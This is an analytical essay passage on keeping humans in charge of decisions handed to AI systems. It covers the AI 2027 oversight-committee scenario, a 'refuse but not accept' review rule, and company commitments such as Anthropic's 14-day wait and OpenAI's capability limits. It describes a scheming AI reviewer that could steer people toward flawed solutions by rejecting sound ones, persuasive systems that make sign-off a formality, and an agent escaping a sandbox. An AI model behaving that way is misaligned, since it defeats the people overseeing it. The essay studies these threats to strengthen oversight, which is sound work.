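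Sign-off can also become a formality. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives an example from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which an American oversight committee is formally in charge of an army of superintelligences. The superintelligences negotiate a complicated treaty with their Chinese counterparts, and the committee doesn't object. Each time it objected in the past, the systems patiently explained why it was wrong, and it was persuaded.

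The committee in the story agrees every time, perhaps rightly, but it would probably agree just as often with superintelligences that had bad aims and were good at explaining. Its approval is therefore no evidence that the treaty is good. A developer could test whether its own board does better by slipping in some proposals with known flaws. If the board approves most of them, the developer should not count the board's approval as a safeguard.

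Kokotajlo's group expects people in power to make two mistakes: trusting AI systems with too much power too early, and then keeping humans in the loop long after those humans mostly get in the way. Leaders may find the second mistake reassuring enough to overlook the first. They could truthfully say that humans were still making all the important decisions, even though the systems could take over at any time.

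Greenblatt went further in a comment on the essay. He thinks giving up control could well be right even while there is still a serious chance that the systems are scheming, because the alternatives may be worse. Kokotajlo replied that people should not treat this as reasonable merely because it will probably happen, though he thought the two disagreed little in substance. The case for giving humans the final say is therefore strongest when people have time to wait, and it weakens if a careless rival is about to launch.

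### Letting AI systems refuse but not accept

A middle position is to let AI systems reject a solution but allow only people to accept one. This uses an AI reviewer's ability to find faults without letting it approve its own successor.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 solutions, half of them sound. Human reviewers accept 10% of the unsound ones and reject 20% of the sound ones. An AI reviewer with the same error rates also checks every solution, and its mistakes are independent of the humans' mistakes. A solution is accepted only if both the human reviewers and the AI accept it.

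| | Sound solutions accepted (of 500) | Unsound solutions accepted (of 500) | Share of accepted solutions that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| People and an honest AI reviewer | 320 | 5 | 1.5% |
| People and an AI reviewer that approves everything | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| People and an AI reviewer that rejects only sound solutions | 0 | 50 | 100% |

An honest reviewer makes false acceptance ten times rarer but raises false rejection from 20% to 36%. This is a good trade-off for an irreversible decision, where false acceptance is usually far worse than false rejection, but it would be a poor one for everyday uses, where the lost benefits may matter more than the occasional failure.

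The rule's main attraction is that even if the AI reviewer is scheming and approves everything, people are no worse off than they would be without it. This assumes that they don't check less carefully because they think the AI has checked too.

The last row shows its main weakness. A scheming reviewer could reject every sound solution, leaving people to choose only among unsound ones. If they kept asking for new submissions until they liked one, they would accept a flawed solution, even though they made the final choice themselves.

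People can guard against this by checking a random sample of the solutions the AI reviewer rejects. In the example, they would approve about 23% of the solutions an honest reviewer rejected, but about 80% of those the scheming one rejected. Even a sample of a few dozen would reveal the difference. A more cautious scheming reviewer might reject only the best few solutions, which would be much harder to notice.

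The developer could also require the AI reviewer to give reasons that people can check, and let people overrule it if the reasons are bad. But if people overruled it whenever they disagreed, its power to reject would have no effect. A close launch date would also be a bad reason to overrule it.

If people misunderstand a sound solution and reject it, the rule cannot correct this false rejection, because no number of AI systems can accept the solution for them. People could let the systems appeal, but a scheming system might be very persuasive, so the limit on repeated attempts should also apply to appeals.

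If people base their own decision only on summaries by the AI system that did the first review, their mistakes are no longer independent of the system's, and most of the gain disappears.

### What the companies have promised

None of the leading companies has adopted this whole procedure, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each committed themselves to, or proposed, parts of it.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train Claude. Under this constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic chose this priority because today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The priority supports people's power to refuse, because they can correct a model only if it lets them. But a model will follow the constitution only if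 its training has worked, so a developer can't use the constitution as evidence that the training worked.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to pause. Even if its argument about careless rivals setting the pace is right, the other measures do not replace a commitment to pause, which fixes in advance what will count as a reason to stop. Amodei now writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The people who would have to reach that conclusion have the most to lose from it, and they would reach it in the middle of a race. The safety goals that Anthropic also set that February are dated and public, but the company can change them.

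Anthropic most recently committed to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland expects this to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. He would like a longer wait than 14 days, but he also sees the 14 days as useful practice.

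Häggström is much less impressed. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the slower speed to 85. Even if Anthropic went through six more generations of models once AI systems were improving themselves, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

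The length of the wait may matter less than how it ends. It ends automatically on the fifteenth day, and Anthropic has not said that anyone must show anything first. The company's usual risk assessments still apply, but the new commitment leaves acceptance as the default. The wait would be a stronger safeguard if it ended only when the company's internal evaluators had finished their work.

OpenAI has proposed something closer to refusal by default. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before going beyond each limit.

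Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between when predicting the next one. A lower figure means better predictions. A developer could use perplexity to determine when it needs to prove that its safeguards are good enough, but not whether they are. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that several properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening, so the first threshold may be close.

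The proposal also addresses the unilateralist's curse, since shared limits would bind the most optimistic developer along with the rest. OpenAI says it has already lost ground to competitors by holding back alone. In September, after an agent broke out of a sandbox, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. Until developers agree on those details, each will keep deciding for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.
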